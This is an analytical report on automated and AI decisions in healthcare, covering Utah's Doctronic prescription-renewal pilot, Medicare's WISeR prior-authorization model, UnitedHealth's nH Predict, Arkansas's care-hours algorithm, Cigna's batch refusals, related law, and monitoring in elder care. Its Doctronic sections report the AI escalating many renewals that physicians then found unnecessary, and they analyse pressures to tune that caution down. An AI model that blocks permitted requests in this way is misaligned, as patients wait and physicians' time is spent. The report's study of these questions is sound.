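TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that physicians who did not accept a renewal wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. These cases were not necessarily errors, because the AI's recommendation may have been right if the test came back normal.

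The 97% agreement rate is generous because a second physician reviewed a recommended renewal only if the first had objected. The second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. A second physician might have had concerns about some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

The objections also don't look like chance differences between doctors. If they were, and the second physicians judged independently, the second physicians should have objected to about 9% of the disputed renewals, as the first physicians did overall. They objected to about a third. The 22 cases in which both physicians wanted more information are probably the best indication of what would go wrong without a prior check. In phase two, these renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician saw them, and in phase three physicians would see only one or two of them.

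Doctronic would have failed Legion's first test. Its 91% agreement rate means about 22 disagreements in 250 cases, and Legion allows at most four. Even a 97% rate would fall short. The comparison is a little unfair if Legion's reviewers don't count a request for more information as disagreement. Still, the same result can be encouraging under one agreement and grounds for stopping under another, depending on what pass mark, if any, each one sets.

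About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Physicians were checking every renewal at the time, so the absence of incidents reflects the AI and the physicians together and is little evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

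### Agreement is not the same as safety

In the five-month results, physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. They could miss a fact the AI had never collected, just as the pharmacist who sees only an AI's summary could.

A hospital may stop a patient's drug because of kidney damage while the old prescription stays active in the pharmacy records. If the patient doesn't mention the change, the AI and the physician can agree on a dangerous renewal.

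In its May memorandum, the AI office says that a full health record may contain blood tests, new diagnoses, discharge summaries and reactions to drugs, while Surescripts mainly shows which prescriptions a patient has filled. It also concedes that this history matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's service is for.

Even so, the office decided not to require the full record. It cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the pilot was supposed to help. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse both. Patients who refuse both can still get a renewal.

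The office's strongest argument is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful than the AI's. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with little time for each. The AI should be compared with this everyday practice, not with an ideal consultation. But the office also points out that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person.

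For riskier drugs, the memorandum proposes rules that make up for some of the missing information. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the AI would ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, which would limit how long an unnoticed error could continue. The patient would also have to see a physician at around day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The memorandum proposes similar visits for patients on long-term prednisone and removes flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. The office's FAQ confirms that flecainide and butalbital, a sedative in some headache tablets, have since come off the list.

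These rules also weaken the office's case against requiring health records. The office had argued that the drug list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. If apixaban needs current laboratory results, the list should have excluded it too.

Another problem is independence, because the results came from Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other and that an outside evaluation had begun. An outside evaluator who only repeated the physicians' review would test whether they were too lenient, but would miss any information the AI had failed to collect. To find such gaps, someone would have to compare a sample of renewals with patients' full records, or follow patients and count hospital visits, bleeds and missed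 doses. Following patients with ordinary renewals in the same way would show whether the AI did better or worse.

The research Doctronic cited in its application does not fill this gap. In a company study of 500 urgent care video visits, its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But planning treatment for a sore throat is very different from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

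### Tuning the AI to escalate less

After the five-month results, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. But the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said of any reduction in it that "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

Oskowitz has a point, because 87 unnecessary escalations in every 1,000 requests use up physicians' time and make patients wait. But the company can't remove just those 87, because it can't identify them until a physician has reviewed them. It can change the rules or thresholds, but that will also release some of the 193 cases that physicians agreed should go to them.

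Suppose Doctronic loosens the rules so that the AI approves 100 of the 280 cases it now escalates. If it picked them at random, about 69 would need a physician, but suppose it picks much better and only 40 do. The AI would then recommend 820 renewals instead of 720, and the number a physician would question would rise from 65 to 105, so agreement would fall from 91% to about 87%. The change spares 60 patients an unnecessary wait but adds 40 doubtful renewals. It is worthwhile only if a doubtful renewal does less than one and a half times as much harm, on average, as an unnecessary wait.

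The tuned AI also needs new evidence. Doctronic can run it on past cases for which it already has physicians' opinions, but if the company used those cases to choose the new rules, the results will look too good. The old AI's record of approvals also doesn't cover the newly approved cases, which the tuned AI approves but the old one did not. A cautious regulator would have physicians keep reviewing these cases before prescriptions reach the pharmacy until there were enough of them to judge. If 100 in every 1,000 requests are newly approved, collecting 250 such cases would take about 2,500 requests.

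The Doctronic agreement anticipates regular software updates but does not restart the count after a change. TechTarget reports that the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a system after its approval with less scrutiny than it had at the start.

There is also some financial pressure to escalate less, because Doctronic's own physicians handle the escalated cases and each one takes up staff time. The first benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is the share of requests that the AI approves, and later ones include speed and customer satisfaction. A company could improve on all of these by escalating less, although the AI office says its agreements are written so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less". Counting the cases that the AI should have escalated but didn't would help offset this pressure, as the ban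 on missed hard stops already does in the care pathway pilots.

### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the Doctronic programme to be "immediately suspended pending further discussion". Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that each renewal requires a fresh assessment of side effects, interactions and dose, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), dates the letter to March, but the letter and the state's reply both give 20 April. The board had discussed the pilot at its March meeting, which may explain the discrepancy.

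The state refused the next day. The heads of Utah's licensing division and AI office wrote in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it at any time. They also objected that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting, and reminded the board that its role was advisory.

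The state's reply is a reasonable defence of phase one. Suspending the pilot then would have removed a service that physicians were already checking and stopped evidence from being collected. The reply is a much weaker defence of phases two and three, when patients will receive renewals that no physician has seen. The board's concern about reassessment applies mainly to those phases. The move from phase one to phase two is therefore a better time to pause than April was, because the state could then require the outside evaluation to be complete and set a minimum level of agreement.

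Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board in a letter on 13 May. It warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous", and that busy physicians might approve whatever the AI recommended. The early results don't show this happening, because the first physician questioned 9% of recommended renewals. But the service was new and under close public scrutiny, and automation bias may increase once physicians have seen thousands of acceptable renewals. Public Citizen asked for records of when physicians override the AI, which would help the state notice if they objected less often. A falling override rate could also mean the AI had improved, so the state would need planted errors or a second review to tell the difference.

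The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June with its own concerns and urged it to press for strong safeguards. By then the state had made some concessions. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI office and the board had set up a joint working group, and that the office now takes new proposals to the group before approving them.

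### What prescribers would accept

The board's doubts seem to be common among American prescribers. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 of them, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that prescribes without a clinician approving each decision.

| Type of prescription | Patients without complex conditions | Patients with complex conditions |
|---|---|---|
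| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% in favour | 14% in favour |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low or high risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

Utah began with simple refills, the only category with noticeable support, and even there fewer than a quarter were in favour. But its list also includes drugs such as apixaban that many prescribers would probably consider high-risk.

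Most respondents would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the AI stopped and passed a case to a clinician whenever its confidence was low. The survey described this confidence as calibrated, but current medical models are often poorly calibrated, so the respondents were accepting a safeguard that may not yet exist. Fixed rules like Legion's avoid part of this problem, because pregnancy triggers an escalation however confident the AI is.

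The prescribers also wanted different information depending on why the AI was unsure. If the evidence supported several treatments, they preferred a summary of the options. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, they preferred no recommendation, which would keep an unreliable suggestion from influencing them. LaRocco and colleagues argue that an AI with all these safeguards would resemble a closely supervised assistant more than an independent prescriber.

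The survey is better evidence of what clinicians will accept than of what is safe. LaRocco and colleagues recruited through email lists at several institutions, so people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. With 136 respondents, the true share behind the 23.5% figure could plausibly be from about 17% to 31%. Clinicians also have a professional interest in who is allowed to prescribe. Their opposition is unlikely to be explained by unfamiliarity with AI, though, since 86% already used it in their work.

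When an AI's decision harmed a patient, respondents mostly blamed organisations such as the developer or the health system, but they accepted more responsibility themselves if the AI had shown them the case first. Utah's agreement with Doctronic puts a physician's name on every renewal, including those the physician never sees, but shields that physician from certain state penalties. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". In May, the AI office proposed deleting that clause, and the office now prohibits companies in its pilots from broadly disclaiming responsibility for medical harm.

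### Where the pilot stands

In July 2026, Perrone reported that physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The original 12 months ended in late October. At that time, the AI office's FAQ still gave October 2026 as the end date and described any continuation as the office's decision. It listed no extension or move to phase two for any medication group.

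Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported on 6 October that Utah had approved three more pilots, in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. The office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals before approval, a step it did not require for Doctronic.

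## What happens when care has to wait for an automated check?

A physician in Utah can take a day to check a prescription renewal without harming a patient who still has tablets at home. Insurers and public programmes also use software to check whether they should pay for care, and the patient may go without that care while they decide.

Suppose software proposes cutting a disabled man's home care from 56 hours a week to 32, and a nurse takes ten days to check the proposal. She finds that the software missed a diagnosis and rejects the cut. He loses no care if his old hours continue during the check, but if the cut takes effect at once, he loses about 34 hours of help with eating, washing and getting out of bed, even though the nurse's review is just as good. Had the cut been right, continuing his old hours would have meant the programme provided about 34 hours of care he didn't need.

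If treatment has not started, there is no care to continue. A patient who needs an injection for back pain stays in pain until someone approves it, unless the doctor gives it without knowing who will pay.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Prior authorization means that a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. Private insurers use it widely, including those that run Medicare Advantage plans for older Americans. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, hardly used it until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. The pilot started in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and a procedure that repairs broken vertebrae with cement.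 In each state, one technology company handles the requests.

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The doctor sends a request and the supporting records to the contractor, directly or through Medicare's regional claims processor.
2. The contractor uses software and clinicians to compare the request with Medicare's existing coverage rules.
3. The contractor normally has three days to decide, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life, health or recovery.
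4. An approval is valid for 120 days. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a specialist.

The software can approve a request by itself, but CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. That clinician works for the contractor, and the guide sets no minimum time for the review.

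Doctors can also treat first and have the claim checked afterwards. Medicare then holds the claim, the doctor has 45 days to send the records, and the contractor has three days to decide after receiving them. Formally, WISeR delays only the payment and never forces a patient to wait. But a doctor who implants a nerve stimulator without approval may never be paid for it, so many will prefer to ask first, and their patients will have to wait for the decision.

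### What a refusal earns

A contractor earns nothing for an approval. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays the contractor 25% of Medicare's average spending on the service in that area, after subtracting a discount for the claims that Medicare would have refused anyway. If the average is $1,000 and Medicare used to refuse 3% of the claims, the contractor gets 25% of $970, or $242.50. A contractor with the lowest quality score gets 10% less, or about $218.

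CMS pays the contractor nothing for a refusal if the doctor successfully resubmits the request within 120 days, and takes the payment back if the doctor or patient later wins an appeal. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* argues that this encourages accurate first decisions, because contractors get at most one payment for a patient's treatment but bear the cost of every resubmission. That argument holds when the doctor persists, but the contractor keeps the $242.50 if the doctor gives up after a wrong refusal.

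The quality penalty is weak by itself, because a contractor whose score fell from the top to the bottom could make up the loss with about 11% more refusals that were not overturned. CMS can also take stronger action by withholding payments, demanding a corrective plan or removing the contractor.

### Three days on paper

CMS was soon warning its own contractors. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that the agency sent to four of the six between January and March 2026:

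| Contractor and state | Problem that CMS raised |
|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal, due on 5 January, still not working on 5 February |

Genzeon accepted full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a compressed start, and said it was meeting the deadlines by 28 February.

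The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the records. EFF also released a status report on a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. On a feedback form about the Ohio contractor, one provider described watching three patients cry at the bedside while they waited to have broken vertebrae repaired. People with complaints are the most likely to fill in such a form, so it isn't evidence of how common these waits were.

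Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. That default puts the risk of an error on Medicare's budget rather than the patient's treatment. But Ohio providers were still reporting long waits in March, and an automatic approval doesn't help a patient if the doctor never hears about it.

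The figures from Washington seem to contradict each other. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* reports that the average turnaround fell from a peak of 8.97 days to 0.51 days by week 11. But in an April survey of 16 hospitals, which Hanson cites, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks.

Each resubmission starts a new three-day clock, so if Virtix refuses a request twice over missing paperwork and then approves it, the company can count three quick decisions while the patient experiences one long wait. Doctors also need a tracking number from Medicare's claims system. Creating one can take 24 to 36 hours, and one Ohio provider reported waiting a month and a half. In June, House Democrats asked CMS for separate figures on the time to a decision, the time from the decision to the tracking number,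 and the total (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). The total is the best measure of the harm from the delay.

### Refusals and reversals

Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to EFF, and Virtix refused more than it approved. Virtix says its usual reason for refusing a request is that the documents don't yet show that the patient meets Medicare's criteria. Some of the patients whose requests it refused may therefore qualify for the treatment but have incomplete paperwork.

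In Texas, the contractor initially approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis summarised by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). Out of every 1,000 requests, 380 failed at first, and people later approved 220 of those and refused 160. If they approved the 220 before any refusal went out, the clinician's review worked as CMS intended and the patients only waited longer. If doctors first had to contest a refusal, other patients with equally good cases may have given up.

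The same analysis puts Medicare Advantage's national approval rate at 92%. CMS chose services for WISeR because it considered them prone to waste, so the gap doesn't prove that WISeR refuses too many requests.

### Did the pilot stop wasteful care or needed care?

CMS has a serious argument for the pilot. Traditional Medicare pays for each service, which rewards doctors for doing more. The agency's request for applications cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unnecessary spinal surgery can injure the patient as well as waste money. CMS also says it tried to exclude services where a delay would be dangerous, and points to an earlier programme that required approval for regular, non-emergency ambulance trips. An evaluation of that programme found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

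Critics reply that elective care can still matter a great deal to someone in pain. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients called the pilot "horrendous". Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, argues that the pilot creates administrative barriers instead of reducing waste. Yaver also notes that CMS announced it within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization.

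The WISeR model may also save less than the attention it has received suggests. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* finds that skin substitutes, which are used on chronic wounds, account for the vast majority of spending on the targeted services. That spending has grown largely because prices rose, and prior authorization does not directly affect prices.

The first independent study of the pilot appeared in *JAMA* in October. In it, Hannah Neprash and colleagues used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*.

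| Service | Fall, January to March | Fall, April to June | Fall over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections for back pain | about 21% | about 9% | 15% |
| Other targeted services | 21% | 18% | about 20% |

Use of services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not decline, which is good evidence that the approval requirement caused the fall in the others. The study doesn't show whether the care patients lost was useful. The researchers suggest that the effect faded because doctors learned the requirements or contractors fixed their early problems. Postponed treatment could also explain part of it. An injection moved from March to April lowers first-quarter use and raises second-quarter use, although the patient has only waited. To find out whether the check helps patients, researchers would have to follow those who went without care and measure their pain, painkiller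 use and later operations.

### Fewer checks, and an uncertain future

CMS has started to exempt doctors with good records. A doctor qualifies with at least ten requests in an assessment period and an approval rate of 90%. Contractors may set a lower threshold but not a higher one. The exemptions were due to begin in Washington on 6 July 2026, with other states to follow, according to the National Law Review.

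Ten requests is a small sample, so a doctor whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time still has about a 38% chance of getting at least nine approved. But the exemption spares reliable doctors' patients the wait, and contractors can still check up to ten records a year from each exempt doctor. If a check finds that a treatment was unnecessary, the patient has already had the care, and Medicare recovers the money from the doctor.

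In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The bill containing the ban stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. Hanson reports that this law expires on 11 December 2026 and that Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

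Any expansion could make delays more dangerous. EFF found an internal planning document from June 2025 that included cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions in later years. A three-day wait may be tolerable before a planned knee procedure, but not for someone who needs an air ambulance.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

WISeR mainly delays care that has not begun, whereas the dispute over nH Predict concerns patients already receiving care. UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, used the tool to estimate from the records of earlier patients how long a patient would need a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital.

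In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company used an automated tool's predictions to override doctors and stop paying for care too early. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, after 19 days of therapy. His family then paid for the nursing home for about a year, until he died. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff plan care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria.

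Even an accurate forecast of how long patients will need care is a bad rule for deciding when to stop paying for it. If the median need among similar patients is 17 days, ending payment on day 17 is too early for half of them. In February 2024 CMS told insurers that they could use software to predict the length of a stay, but could not end coverage based on the prediction alone and had to reassess the patient first.

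The families claim that the tool has a 90% error rate, because about nine in ten refusals that patients appealed were reversed. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That would be about two appeals per 1,000 refusals, probably from people with unusually strong cases, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the other 998. The low appeal rate does suggest that appeals are a poor safeguard.

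In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the court can examine whether they did. The judge also excused the families from completing Medicare's slow appeals process first. His ruling moved the case to the exchange of evidence without deciding whether the allegations are true.

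### Home-care hours in Arkansas

The man in the opening example has a real counterpart in Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses there used their own judgment to recommend how much home care a disabled person should get from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The state then switched to an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked questions, but software used the answers to place the person in a group, which determined the hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes how Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse could not change the result.

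Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the state had to explain in court how the software worked. The lawsuit showed that the company that programmed it had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. The software also failed to account properly for diabetes. Other errors came from the assessment questions. For example, one assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated.

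In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice and a chance to comment before adopting it. He did not rule that a state may never set care hours by algorithm, or that the coding errors alone made this algorithm unlawful. Proper notice might have exposed the errors earlier, because doctors and patients could have asked how the software handled particular diagnoses.

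Federal Medicaid rules include a default similar to the safer one in the opening example. If a person asks for a hearing before a cut to their services takes effect, the state must generally continue those services until the hearing is decided. But the person has to act quickly, and if they lose, the state may try to recover the cost of the services. Someone told only that a computer has calculated fewer hours has little idea whether an appeal is worth that risk.

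### 1.2 seconds per claim

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes an extreme example of doctors signing refusals without reviewing the claims. Cigna's software, PxDx, flagged claims in which the test or treatment didn't match an approved list of diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

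Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster. It also said that most of these checks took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That distinction is fair, and it makes PxDx more like WISeR's treat-first option than like its prior authorization. The patient gets the treatment but may also get an unexpected bill, which may make them hesitate to have the next test.

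Cigna's approval step added little more than a doctor's name to the refusal. Automation bias can't explain much of this, because a doctor who never opens the file hasn't formed a judgment for the software to influence.

### What the law requires of the person who signs

California's SB 1120, the best-known American law on the subject, passed in 2024 and took effect in January 2025. Under the law, AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Because the ban covers delays, an insurer can't have its software hold a request indefinitely instead of refusing it.

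Other states have followed with different wording, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a broader rule in Article 22.

| Rule | Refusals | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| WISeR | A clinician must review each one | Software may approve alone |
| California, SB 1120 | A qualified professional must decide after considering the individual case | Software may approve alone |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | A medical director must review each one and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | No matching requirement |
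| Texas, SB 815 | An automated system may not make the decision, even in part | No matching ban |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | Same rule |

The American state laws generally don't bind traditional Medicare, so Arizona's and Texas's rules don't cover WISeR patients in those states. These state laws also generally don't bind employers that pay their staff's medical costs themselves.

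The text of SB 1120 and HB 2175 requires more than a doctor's signature. A doctor who clicks through 50 refusals without opening a file has not considered anyone's medical history, but a regulator who sees only the signed forms can't detect this. The regulator would need the insurer's computer logs to see how long each review took, whether the doctor opened the records and how often doctors overruled the software. SB 1120 opens the software to inspection, which helps, but the doctor's working habits matter at least as much.

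Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A fully automated decision can use health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

European courts have made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token human, though the wording seems to allow it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated.

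Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, if an insurer's doctors nearly always follow a program's recommendation, the recommendation could count as the decision, even if a doctor signs the letter. The court has not yet applied this reasoning to medical coverage.

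In a 2025 case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated system used their data. People in Arkansas had to sue to get that kind of information.

The American rules treat approvals and refusals differently because a wrong refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money. This makes sense for coverage decisions, and it lets most patients with straightforward requests avoid waiting for a clinician. But an approval can also harm a patient if it leads to an unnecessary spinal operation. In Utah's prescription pilot, where the AI in effect authorises the treatment, a wrong approval is the greater danger, and a law modelled on SB 1120 would not prevent it.

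## What should trigger a pause when privacy or dignity is at stake?

An insulin pump suspends delivery when its sensor readings predict low glucose, but no sensor detects humiliation. If a care home camera films a resident while a carer washes her, software can measure her posture and how long she has been out of bed, but the picture doesn't show whether she minds being watched.

A stop also has to come before the harm, because nobody can take back a picture once someone has seen it. Harm can happen even when the software is right. Suppose it correctly recognises, with 99% confidence, that a resident has wet the bed, and it messages her son. She may not have wanted him to know, but a pause condition based on low confidence would not hold the message.

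The response to an alert can do harm too. *Designing for dignity*, an article on AI in elder care, describes a California pilot in which an older woman's fall detector kept giving false alarms, which brought unannounced visits from social services. She felt watched and powerless, and her part in the pilot ended with the detector switched off.

### What dignity requires

Care ethics and law use several ideas of dignity, and each suggests a different question to ask before a monitoring system acts.

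| Idea of dignity | What violates it | Question to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal worth, which nobody can lose | Degrading treatment, or using a person merely as a means | Does this serve the resident, or only the budget? |
| Autonomy | Acting on people without their agreement | Has she agreed, and does she still agree? |
| Identity | Care that damages a person's sense of who they are | Would this embarrass her in particular, and in front of whom? |
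| Relationship | Care that replaces attention with procedure | Will this bring a carer to her or keep one away? |

Human rights law builds on the idea of equal worth, which owes much to Kant. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* (2025) starts from patients' legal rights to be free from degrading treatment and to have their private life respected. It concludes that hospitals should not use technology to reduce the time staff spend with patients. The philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt developed the idea of dignity as identity, which illness and careless treatment can damage. *Designing for dignity* illustrates the relational idea with the example of a dementia home that installed software to recognise agitation. Over time, staff relied more on the software's cues than on their own contact with residents.

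These ideas conflict when a resident with advanced dementia doesn't know that there is a camera. If dignity depends on what she feels, a picture she never learns about may do her no harm. If it depends on autonomy, someone else has still made a decision that was hers to make. If it depends on identity, there can even be a reason to use the camera. Stephen, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention*, report the view that a camera can be more respectful than regular in-person checks for residents who find those checks intrusive.

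Software can look up the answer to only one of the four questions, whether a resident has agreed, because a home can record that. For the other three, designers have to choose an event that usually comes just before the harm, such as a carer drawing the bed curtain, and make the system pause when it happens.

### How well monitoring works

From March 2021 to March 2022, South Australia tested cameras and microphones in bedrooms and common areas at two state-run facilities for older people. Crikey (2022) reports that the software was meant to detect falls, screams and calls for help, and that an off-site centre then phoned the staff. The system raised more than 12,000 alerts that nobody could verify, or about 33 a day. InnovationAus' *‘Botched’ aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts* quotes the evaluators' finding that staff crouching, a movement the system was programmed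 to detect, caused a high percentage of them.

*Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (Parliament of South Australia, 2022) reports that staff could not keep up with the alerts in the final months, and at least once did not respond to a real fall. Australia's health department later said that participating residents, families and staff had broadly accepted the system, and that the false alerts had put nobody in danger (SEN.news). The claim about danger is hard to reconcile with the unanswered fall. The reported acceptance is weak evidence because residents could opt out at any time, so those who disliked the devices may have left the trial.

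Newer systems do better but still miss many falls. In *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) put depth cameras on the bedroom ceilings of seven residents at a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. The 6,272 hours of recordings contained 74 falls. The AI detected 39, while staff reported 21. After an update, the AI detected 23 of the last 34 falls.

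Just over half of the AI's alerts, about 47, were false. At that rate, a home with 50 such rooms would get about nine false alerts a day and seven or eight true ones. These residents fell unusually often, so false alerts would make up a larger share in most homes.

Detecting more falls doesn't necessarily prevent them. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a Korean cancer ward whose system had recognised 99.7% of falls in a laboratory test. Patients fell 17 times in 3,002 admissions with the system and 20 times in 3,002 similar admissions before it, a difference that could easily be chance. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review, found that only one of the nine detection-system studies that counted falls showed a significant reduction.

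*The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review, cites a more encouraging result: night-time falls dropped by 48% in a study of one camera system in dementia units. One favourable study of one product doesn't outweigh the others, but the results may also differ because the systems do different things. An alert sent after a fall can only bring help sooner, whereas an alert that someone is getting out of bed leaves a chance to prevent the fall.

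Sensors in incontinence pads raise fewer privacy problems than cameras, since carers see only a coloured signal on a phone. In *Effectiveness of Smart Continence Care*, Van Cooten, Gielissen and colleagues (2025) tested the sensors with 156 people with profound disabilities in six Dutch care organisations. Over 12 weeks the sensors did not reduce leaks, but carers using them changed each person's pads about two fewer times a week than carers in the comparison group did. Fewer unnecessary changes mean fewer intrusions, although the trial found no effect on quality of life.

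### What residents, families and staff say

Of the 35 studies of video monitoring that Stephen and colleagues reviewed, 86% examined staff views, but few examined the views of patients or residents. In one American hospital survey of 52 patients and relatives, 42% said the cameras protected patients "very well" and only 6% raised concerns. But 44% said nobody had explained how the hospital protected their privacy, so some may not have known what to be concerned about.

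Families tend to support cameras more than residents do. Local Government Lawyer's *Care watchdog board to consider final report on use of surveillance* mentions research in which 90% of families supported them but fewer than half of residents did. Families may also overestimate how well cameras protect residents. In an Australian survey that Stephen and colleagues describe, relatives assumed that somebody monitored the cameras continuously and could respond at once, which was not always true.

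Staff have mixed feelings about video observation. Nurses often value a "second pair of eyes", but in one Dutch study they were more likely to call video observation a form of restraint than to call bed alarms one. Some care home staff also worry about being watched themselves. Dementia Australia's *Review into Technology and CCTV in aged care South Australia* (2022) cites a 2019 study of psychiatric units in which cameras made residents and staff feel safer but did not improve security.

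### Consent when a person has dementia

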